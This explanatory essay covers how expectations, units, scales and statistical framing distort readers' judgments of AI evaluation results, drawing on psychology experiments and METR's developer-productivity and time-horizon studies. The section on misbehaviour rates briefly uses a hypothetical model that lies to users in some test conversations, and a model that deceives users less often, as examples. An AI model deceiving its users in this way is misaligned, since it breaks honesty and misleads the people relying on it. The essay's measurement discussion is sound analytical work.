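# How expected effect sizes distort readers' judgments of AI evaluation results

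## What an evaluation reports and what counts as an effect size

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do (a capability evaluation) or what harm it might do or help people do (a risk evaluation). AI companies, independent testers and government institutes run both kinds and publish the results as numbers. Officials, journalists and other readers must judge whether a number is large or small, and they often judge wrongly. Some mistake the unit, some treat an uneven scale as even, and some compare the result with a mistaken idea of how big it should be. The size a reader expects before seeing the result is the expected effect size, or the reader's prior.

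The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "evaluations" to mean any systematic assessment of an AI system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. Outside readers mostly see the results as one of five kinds of number.

### Five kinds of result

The most familiar evaluation result is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. On HLE-Diamond, a benchmark of 1,000 difficult questions, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models. Even a simple percentage like this averages over different kinds of question. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 78%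 of the reasoning questions right but 58% of the knowledge questions.

A capability index is a single score computed from many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine tests, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and a median of 40 for comparable models. The score has no natural unit and is not a percentage of questions answered correctly. One of the nine tests yields an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players.

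The time horizon looks more concrete because it is measured in hours. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, developed the measure. Its staff time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest time horizon among public models at 27 hours.

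Uplift is how much better people perform with an AI model than without it. Risk evaluators care about it because a model that can recite biology facts may still be of little help to a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The organisers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more recent pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of model-training code run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

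That 1.8 is not uplift in the strict sense, since nobody in the pilot worked without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that safety researchers use "uplift" with danger in mind, while researchers who study human performance use it for any gain in output. The guidelines avoid it as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect.

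The last measure is the misbehaviour rate, the share of test runs in which a model does something its testers class as harmful or dishonest. For example, a hypothetical model that lied to its user in 12 of 1,000 test conversations would have a rate of 1.2%. A similar measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model presents false information as fact. Artificial Analysis measures it on a benchmark of factual knowledge and gives avoiding hallucination a 5% weight in its index. Misbehaviour rates tend to be close to zero, and readers have little sense of what a doubling means at that level.

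### Size, baseline and certainty

An effect size is the size of the measured difference between a result and a baseline, which may be an earlier model, a human group, or people working without AI. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computing students, Krishnamachari (2026) advises comparing a new method with the strongest reasonable alternative, because a win over a weak one is worth almost nothing.

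The choice of baseline can determine whether a result looks like progress. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied an automatic translator for text messages to an American emergency line. They point out that people often compare machine translation with no translation, although the law's baseline is a qualified human interpreter. Almost any translator is a large improvement over no translation, but the same product may be worse than an interpreter.

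Once the baseline is fixed, there are several correct ways to express the difference. In an invented example used from here on, a model scores 60% on a test and its successor scores 70%. The absolute change is the difference between the two scores in their own units, here 10 percentage points. (A percentage point is the unit for subtracting one percentage from another.) The relative change is that difference as a share of the baseline, here 10/60, or about 17%. The failure rate also fell from 40% to 30%, a relative drop of 25%.

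Absolute and relative change can also grow at very different rates. Krishnamachari's running example comes from computer scheduling, not AI. A policy of serving the job with the least work remaining cuts the average completion time by 63% when the system is lightly loaded and by 92% when it is heavily loaded. The absolute saving rises from 6 units of time to 71. A reader who sees only the percentages would think the policy about 1.5 times as useful under heavy load, but it saves users nearly twelve times as much time.

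Neither form of change takes account of how much individuals differ. A standardized effect size does so by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual outcomes. The usual version is Cohen's d:

d = (mean 1 − mean 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individual outcomes typically lie from their average. Suppose people with an AI model average 75 points on some task and people without it average 70. If the standard deviation is 10 points, d is 0.5; if it is 20 points, d is 0.25, although the gain is still 5 points. Researchers like d because it lets them compare studies that used different scales, but it leaves out the original unit. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, a randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations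 among sections of the same course. Few people outside education research could tell from that figure whether the loss was trivial or severe. If the standard deviation of grades were 10 points out of 100, the loss would be 3.7 points.

The size of a difference is separate from how sure one can be that it exists. A confidence interval is a range that shows how precisely testers have estimated a quantity, such as an average. If they repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A difference is usually called statistically significant when its 95% interval excludes zero.

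Readers can't tell how large a gain is from the word "significant" in a headline, as the 60% and 70% scores show. If each model answers its own random sample of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result is not significant. With 1,000 questions each, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, and the result is clearly significant. The best estimate of the gain is 10 points in both cases. A gain of only half a point, from 60.0% to 60.5%, would also be significant if each model answered 100,000 questions.

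More data narrows a confidence interval but does not change outcome variability, which is how much individual outcomes differ. Testers can therefore estimate an average very precisely even when outcomes vary widely across people or tasks.

### From a number to a judgment

Between a published number and a reader's verdict of "large" or "small" lie four steps, and a distinct error belongs to each.

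The reader first works out the unit, or what the number counts. A mistake at this step is a *unit error*. If the old model scored 60% and the new one scored 70%, a reader who takes "10 percentage points" for 10 percent will put the new score at 66%, and one who reads "17% better" and adds 17 points will put it at 77%. Readers can also mistake the unit of a time horizon. The first of the frequently asked questions in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is whether the figure means how long an AI system can act on its own. It actually refers to how long a human expert would need for the task, and AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

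Next the reader judges how far apart 60% and 70% are on the scale. A *scale error* means treating equal steps as equal differences when they are not. The ten points reflect a modest advance if the questions the new model picked up were barely harder than those the old one could already answer, but a great advance if they were among the hardest on the test. The two percentages are the same in either case. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

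Indexes have a related weakness, because their makers can change the scale. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index in October 2026, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose developers publish it for download) grew from 3 points to 12.

Readers then compare the result with what they expected. A score of 70% will look like a leap to a reader who expected 62% and a stall to one who expected 85%. Both have read the number correctly and may fully understand the scale. An *expectation error* occurs when the expected effect size is mistaken, so that a reader who interprets the result correctly still misjudges its size. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, requires an expectation, so having one is a problem only when it has a poor basis.

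Finally, the reader judges what the result means in practice. A success rate of 70% may be enough for a tool that drafts code for an engineer to check, but far too low for one that sets drug doses unsupervised. A *decision error* is a wrong inference from the size of a result to the size of its consequences. Readers of AI evaluations are especially prone to it because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

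Errors at different steps can hide one another. The reader who mistook 10 percentage points for 10 percent, and so believes the score is 66%, will not notice the mistake if they expected 66%. A sensible verdict is therefore weak evidence that the reader understood the number, and experiments have to examine the steps separately. Most of the relevant experiments tested readers of medical, educational or invented results. Applying their findings to AI evaluations is an inference, though a reasonable one where the format of the number is the same.

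### The readers

Researchers read evaluations to decide which methods work, and they are the readers best equipped to go back to the raw data, but even they face gaps in what is reported. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other party's score to check it against.

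Journalists can change the unit of a result when they report it to the public. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) described METR's chart as showing AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The chart showed a doubling in the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate. Whether that makes a model twice as good depends on how "good" is scaled, which the chart cannot settle. According to Court and colleagues, members of the public who never see such a chart, and many buyers of AI products, have little information beyond promotional material.

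Effect size matters most to officials. A regulator weighing safeguards against biological misuse needs to know how much uplift a model gives, since almost any reference work gives some. Local officials may have no figures at all. Court and colleagues visited an emergency call centre in a city of 900,000 people, where staff were using a translator that supported 55 languages. Its supplier had given them no evaluation data. National policymakers have figures, but Bengio and colleagues observe that no comprehensive, continuously updated account of AI capabilities exists, nor any widely accepted way of classifying them, so policymakers must work from "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources".

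Each of those figures has its own unit, baseline and date. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the 50% time horizon of the best systems in software development at just over two hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, but they used newer and harder tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, an official who still used the earlier figure as a yardstick would have expected less than a tenth of the later one.

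## How a reader's expectation changes the meaning of a result

Readers' expectations can change how they judge a result in two ways. Readers guess the size of an effect when a report leaves it out, and they compare the size with what they expected when the report states it. Psychologists have studied this mainly with stories about health and education, not AI.

### When the report leaves out the size

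News stories about research often say that one group did better than another without saying by how much. In *A Practical Significance Bias in Laypeople's Evaluation of Scientific Findings*, Michal and Shah (2024) tested how American adults read such stories in two online studies with 800 participants in total. In the first (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Discerning Discoveries*), nearly 400 people read about an invented trial of a new mathematics curriculum. The new curriculum cost considerably more than the old one, under which 25% of pupils were proficient at both the start and the end of the year. One version of the story put the gain at 10%, another put it at 2%, and a third said only that proficiency had improved.

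Readers who saw no figure were as likely to recommend the curriculum as those who saw the large gain, and more likely than those who saw the small one. Only 10% of the readers who saw no figure remarked that it was missing. The second study found the same pattern when it replaced the curriculum with an energy bar that supposedly improved alertness and cost twice as much as an ordinary bar.

Michal and Shah expected people to be less keen on a small effect if they first had to consider it. They therefore asked some of the readers who saw the small gain to rate whether it was meaningful and worth the cost before they recommended anything. *Effect Size Matters*, by Stewart-Williams, reports that this prompt made no significant difference overall. Numeracy, the ability to use mathematics in everyday situations, mattered more. People with low numeracy were more likely than others to endorse an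 intervention with a small effect, even after the prompt. Publishing the figure corrected the average reader's judgment but helped much less when readers had trouble telling a small gain from a large one.

A recommendation shows that readers acted as if the effect were large, but not how large they thought it was. *How to reduce practical significance bias in science communication with pre-service teachers?* (2026) describes two experiments in which trainee teachers estimated a standardized difference. Their average estimates were between 0.91 and 1.42, when the true value was 0.2. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would mean imagining a gain of 9 to 14 points when the real gain was 2.

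Merk, Bez and Schmidt, in *Evidenz. Besser. Kommunizieren*, found a similar overestimate with real data. They showed 195 trainee teachers in Germany how far the country's average reading score in PISA, an international school test, had fallen between 2015 and 2022. Some saw a newspaper's line chart of the averages, which left out how much pupils differ, and others saw two overlapping curves. The researchers then asked for the probability of superiority, which here was the chance that a random pupil from 2015 read better than a random pupil from 2022. The true figure was 58%, but the median answer was 80% among those who saw the line chart and 73% among those who saw the curves. The average had fallen by 28 points, and it would have had to fall by about 120 for 80% to be right. Part of the overestimate may come from the answer format. Participants used a slider that ran from 50% to 100%, so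 anyone who was unsure and stopped near the middle would have answered about 75%.

The word "significant" can also make readers think an effect is larger, even if they have studied statistics. *The significance fallacy in inferential statistics* (2015) reports two experiments in which students with considerable statistical training estimated larger effects for a study if its description called the result significant. Readers probably also imagine a larger improvement when a developer announces that a new AI model is "significantly more honest".

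When a report gives a relative change without the baseline, readers have to supply their own. In *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied what readers assume. Earlier experiments had mostly used hypothetical medical choices, but this one used a real story on the BBC News website in March 2019. The story linked eating mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. Some visitors read that mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. Others read that 19 in 100 people who ate few mushrooms had the condition, compared with 9 in 100 who ate more. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who then answered a survey. Of these, 189 had read only "50%" and had to estimate the two risks.

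Their median estimates were 17 and 9 in 100, very close to the truth, but 97% of these readers were wrong. The median error for the higher risk was 11 per 100, more than half of the risk itself, and 30 of the 189 gave figures that implied mushrooms raised the risk. Readers who had seen both figures had a median error of 0, as expected, because they only had to remember what they had read. The experiment is more useful as a measure of how widely people's guesses about a missing baseline vary. Farmer and colleagues think the medians were close to the truth because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but that doesn't make any one reader's guess more accurate.

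Readers also seem not to notice that they are guessing. They rated the two versions of the story as equally easy to understand, unless the survey had first asked them to work out the absolute risks from "50%", in which case they gave lower ratings. Neither education nor self-rated understanding predicted whose estimates were accurate.

The participants were volunteers, older and better educated than the general population, and the experiment used a single story. Farmer and colleagues warn that errors would not cancel out for an obscure risk or one that most people misjudge. The same probably goes for misbehaviour rates. If a developer reports that a new model deceives users half as often as the last one, even the average reader's estimate of the actual rate may be badly wrong.

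### When the report states the size

Suppose a trial finds that an AI assistant cuts the time people need for a task by 10%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the saving then runs from about −10% to 30%. Before the trial, one reader expected a saving of 40% and another expected none. Each thought it about two-thirds likely that the true saving was within 10 points of their guess (a standard deviation of 10 points).

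Bayesian updating has a simple form when both the expectation and the measurement error follow the bell-shaped normal distribution:

updated estimate = expected effect + w × (measured effect − expected effect)

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the expectation, e is the standard error of the measurement, and w is the share of the distance to the measured effect that the reader should move. With s and e both at 10, w is 100/200, or 0.5. The two readers should therefore each move halfway:

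- the reader who expected 40%: 40 + 0.5 × (10 − 40) = 25%
- the reader who expected 0%: 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5%

The trial has cut their disagreement from 40 points to 20. Each is also more certain, because the standard deviation of their estimate has fallen from 10 points to about 7.

The reader who expected a 40% saving is disappointed, and the one who expected none is encouraged. If asked about the trial, the first might call the saving small and the second promising. Yet the disappointed reader's estimate of how much time the assistant saves is still five times the encouraged reader's.

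### How expectations distort

Neither reader has made a mistake so far. They disagree because they started with different expectations, and the trial was too imprecise to bring their conclusions together. An expectation becomes a problem if it has no good basis or if the reader misuses it.

The effect size a reader expects may be wrong. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, describe several ways researchers arrive at one. Published studies tend to overstate effects because statistically significant results are more likely to appear in print. Experts rely on those studies and on their own hopes. A small pilot study avoids both problems but is usually too noisy to be useful. The standardized effects conventionally labeled "small", "moderate" and "large" can also be far larger than is realistic in fields where most improvements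 are incremental.

One of their examples is a doctor who planned to enrol 126 high-risk coronavirus patients in a drug trial, enough to detect a 25-percentage-point gain in survival. The doctor accepted that the drug might not work, but thought 25 points a conservative guess if it did and saw no need to prepare for a gain of 10. With 126 patients, a real gain of 10 points would have had only about a one-in-five chance of reaching statistical significance, so the trial would most likely have been considered a failure even though the drug saved one patient in ten.

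An expectation can also be too firm. If the reader who expected a 40% time saving had given that guess a standard deviation of 5 points, w would fall to 0.2 and the updated estimate would be 34%. That is reasonable if the guess is based on years of good data. But Gelman and colleagues note that people are usually overconfident, and that the ranges they call 95% certain contain the truth much less than 95% of the time. The formula can't correct for this because it uses whatever standard deviation the reader states. A large surprise should therefore make readers doubt the expectation itself. Even with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reader who expected 40% should have given a measured saving of 10% or less only about a 1 in 60 chance.

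A third mistake is to act on how surprising a result is and ignore the estimate it leads to. Suppose the assistant pays for itself if it saves at least 15% of people's time. The disappointed reader, whose estimate is now 25%, should buy it, and the encouraged reader, whose estimate is 5%, should not. If they follow their feelings, they will do the opposite. Much commentary on AI invites this mistake by calling results "disappointing" or "impressive". Those words compare a result with somebody's forecast, so even the most capable model ever tested can be "disappointing" if everyone expected more.

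#### Hindsight bias

People who have seen a result also tend to believe they had expected it more than they really had, which is called hindsight bias. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes some of the first experiments. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some accounts ended by stating an outcome. Fischhoff assigned these endings at random, so most were false.

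In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome was more likely if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who didn't know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff then told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how much they would have known.

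Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The tendency to remember lower probabilities for events they believed had not happened was much weaker.

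Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a standardized effect of 0.60. The failures were in 2024 and 2025. The experiment most relevant to readers of evaluations, by Slovic and Fischhoff in 1977, was about the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of it, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. The bias is probably real, but not strong enough to show up in every sample. Most of this work is about how likely an outcome seemed, so the claim that people misremember the size of the effect they expected from an AI model is a plausible extrapolation.

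Readers can change their minds after seeing a result without showing hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of someone drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue. If the first four balls are two of each colour and the fifth is blue, the person has good reason to think blue more likely than before. Similarly, the reader who expected a 40% time saving is right to lower that estimate to 25%, and would be wrong only if they later claimed to have expected 25% all along.

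Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people who forget how often they were surprised have less reason to improve their predictions. Someone who underestimated several AI models in a row, but wrongly remembers expecting each result, will trust their next guess too much.

#### Anchoring

The effects of an expectation are easy to confuse with anchoring, which is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust too little from it, even if the number is irrelevant to the question. Merk and colleagues cite an experiment in which trainee teachers judged how far they could rely on the result of a small laboratory study. The sample size of a much larger study they had read about earlier distorted their answers.

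An expectation is a belief about the quantity being measured, which the reader can give reasons for and should drop if those reasons turn out to be bad. An anchor is a number that can influence the reader's estimate without any reasons, so its influence may remain even after the reader learns that it is irrelevant.

Anchoring and expectation both pull a reader's estimate towards the starting number, but an expectation can also push their verdict on the result in the opposite direction. A reader who expected a 40% time saving ends up with a higher estimate than a reader without that expectation, and a lower opinion of the result. Anchoring alone would raise the estimate without causing disappointment, because a reader who never believed the 40% figure would not be let down by a smaller saving.

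Anchoring may help explain hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people trying to recall a forecast they made start from what they know now and don't adjust far enough back towards what they knew then.

### Why expectations should still count

One could object that readers should use their expectations, and that much of what looks like bias is common sense. A reader with no expectations would have to take every published number at face value. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that plausibility should be important in judging research, and shows that people are less likely to believe far-fetched results when they are told why a treatment is implausible.

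A reader's expectations can protect them from believing an inflated estimate. A randomized study published in 2013 estimated that a programme for young children had raised their earnings as adults by 42%. Gelman and colleagues conclude that this estimate is probably far too high. Programmes like this surely do little for many children, so for the average to be 42%, some of the others would need to have at least doubled their earnings.

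Readers also have a reason to assume that an unstated effect is large, since journalists rarely write about trivial findings. Stewart-Williams says that readers assume this "not unreasonably." The statistics students who read that a result was significant even gave estimates quite close to the effect sizes in the original papers.

Much of this is right, but an estimate can match a published effect size and still be far from the truth, because published effects tend to be too large. A reader who guesses an unstated effect size should also allow for a wide range. Michal and Shah's readers had some reason to suppose that the curriculum worked well, but they were wrong to treat a guess as a finding, and nine in ten gave no sign of noticing that the effect size was missing.

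A reader's expectation should also carry less weight as the data improve. In the earlier example, an AI model scored 70% on a test where its predecessor scored 60%, and a reader had expected 85%, a gain of 25 points. Suppose the standard deviation of that expectation was 10 points. If each model answered 100 questions, the reader should now put the true gain at about 15 points. If each answered 1,000, the estimate should be about 11 points, close to the measured gain of 10. A reader who still insisted on 15 after 1,000 questions would be giving good evidence too little weight. The expectation can still reasonably shape their view of what the gain means outside the test, since the extra questions provide little evidence about that.

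### Building a realistic expectation

Gelman and colleagues propose a way to form a better expectation before a study begins. They suggest starting with how the effect might vary from person to person, and advise against guessing the average effect directly.

The first step is to choose a plausible effect, X, for someone on whom the treatment works as intended. In real conditions most people will get less than that, so a reasonable range is from zero to X, with a middle value of half of X. Some people will get nothing at all because the treatment never reaches them. Patients forget their pills, and students don't pay attention. If p is the share of such people, then:

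average effect ≈ (1 − p) × 0.5 × X

Gelman and colleagues set p at 50% by default for direct interventions in medicine and social science, which makes the expected average a quarter of X. They set p at 90% for marketing, which most people ignore, so the expected average is a twentieth of X.

They did not develop the method for AI evaluations, but it suits uplift, which is usually an average over people. Suppose the AI assistant in the time-saving example cuts task time by 40% for someone who uses it well on work that suits it. If half the participants barely use it, or have tasks it can't help with, the formula gives an average saving of 10%. The reader who expected 40% may have had an accurate idea of what the assistant can do and mistaken it for what the trial would find, in which case the measured 10% is no reason for disappointment.

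The expected average effect also depends on who takes part. In a hypothetical medical trial that Gelman and colleagues describe, a treatment raises survival by 65 percentage points among carefully screened participants but by only 20 points in a broader group. An uplift trial that recruits only people with something to gain from AI, or uses only tasks that AI models do well, could similarly overstate the benefit to everyone else.

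There is little evidence so far that the method improves forecasts. Gelman and colleagues tried versions of it on three researchers who were planning studies. All three liked the exercise, but one did not change their estimate and another ended up with a figure they found implausible. The paper also applies the method to an earlier survey on whether knowing someone from a social group, such as gay or recently unemployed people, changes political attitudes. Most of the estimated effects in that survey were between 0.05 and 0.1 on a five-point scale, smaller than the researchers had anticipated. Working from how many people were open to persuasion, and in which direction, they now get an expected effect of 0.1. But they did this calculation after they knew the survey's results, and they admit that several of the inputs were arbitrary, so hindsight could easily have influenced which values they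 chose.

The formula can only lower the initial guess, which helps a reader who expects too much, but readers of AI evaluations can also expect too little. An official who still used the two-hour time horizon as a yardstick in late 2026 would have made the error worse by dividing it by four. Gelman and colleagues recommend using past data instead of the formula when there is plenty from the same design and population. For an AI measure that changes quickly, this would mean starting from recent results on the same test and allowing for how fast they have been rising.

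## How far expectations about AI have missed measured effects

People misremember what they expected, so the best evidence of how wrong expectations about AI have been comes from forecasts recorded before the result. Few such forecasts concern AI's effect on real work. The most careful set comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025, with AI tools that are now long out of date.

### The 2025 developer trial

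*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. The 16 participants developed large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

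Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts received a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction. The table converts each answer into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

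| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

Every group expected, on average, that AI would save time, but tasks took longer with it. The developers' forecast was off by 43 percentage points and the experts' forecasts by nearly 60. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been close to zero. Even with a 2% slowdown, the developers' forecast would be off by 26 points.

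The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect the time those tasks took. Their predicted times for each task had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match.

After about 15 tasks each, the developers had barely corrected their mistake, and their estimate of the time saved had fallen by only 4 points. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they couldn't compare times for the same task. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the output and waiting. Some said working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

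The expectation may also have caused some of the slowdown. Developers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, so anyone who knew that it would slow them down could have worked without it. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five factors that probably contributed.

The experts' forecasts were reasonable given the published research. Two earlier experiments on artificial coding tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the forecasts fell almost exactly midway between them. The larger figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which programmers built a web server with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Becker and colleagues point out that this task was very basic and probably similar to much of the code that AI models learn from. Such experiments were a poor guide to work on a million lines of code that the developers already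 knew well.

Becker and colleagues also warn against concluding from their study that AI slows developers in general. They think AI could have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to speed up even developers like those in their study.

### Why the repeat is hard to interpret

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, AI cut it by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

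At face value, the slowdown had become a modest saving, though neither result is statistically significant. But METR considers the data unreliable evidence of AI's effect, mainly because developers' high expectations of AI now affected which developers and tasks the experiment could measure. More developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

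Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. The true average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI helps with from the experiment, the measured saving will be only about 7%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

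A reanalysis of the data supports the worry about missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, and the tasks they withheld were probably among those with the most to gain. METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially.

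It is unclear whether the original forecast of a 24% reduction in task time had come true by late 2025. The forecast falls inside the interval for the returning developers but outside the one for the new developers, and both intervals probably underestimate the time saved because of the missing tasks. METR's November 2026 pilot gave everyone an AI model, which removed the reason to refuse but left no unaided work for comparison.

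### A forecast that looked too low

Forecasts of test results are easier to score, although the score can change during the year. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the answer would lie between about 15 and 40.

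In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra had forecast growth from 5 hours to 24 over the year, or about 2.3 doublings. Growth from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.3 doublings, so more than half of the forecast growth seemed to have happened already. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

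The February measurement was very imprecise because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a capable model. Its confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours, which would have meant almost no progress, to 66 hours, nearly three times the forecast for December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally but had other reasons to revise the forecast. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had written large programs that would have taken people weeks or months.

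In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The longest time horizon they reported, 27 hours, is close to the January forecast and far below the March guess. But it comes from a different set of tasks, so we can't tell from it which prediction was more accurate.

Cotra's guess of 100 hours was about tasks like those in METR's old set, and Cotra had doubted that METR could create enough of them to measure a time horizon that long. The human working times used to estimate time horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in those times could shift METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would put the February estimate of 12 hours anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

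### One scenario, several verdicts

*AI 2027*, an influential scenario published in 2025, predicted rapid AI progress in enough detail that people have checked it against several kinds of results, and they have reached very different conclusions.

The scenario's benchmark predictions were too optimistic at first. In tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread about OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, one commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that month. The best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so AI models had made about half the predicted gain.

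Others had also thought progress might be faster than it turned out to be. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt had taken the faster scenario seriously but had not firmly forecast it, so it is weaker evidence than Cotra's numbers.

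On the speed of AI research, by contrast, *AI 2027* now looks too cautious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the answer as roughly a doubling of speed, several months ahead of the scenario. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz puts the pace of capability progress at about 1.3 to 3 times what it was before October 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside readers can't check it.

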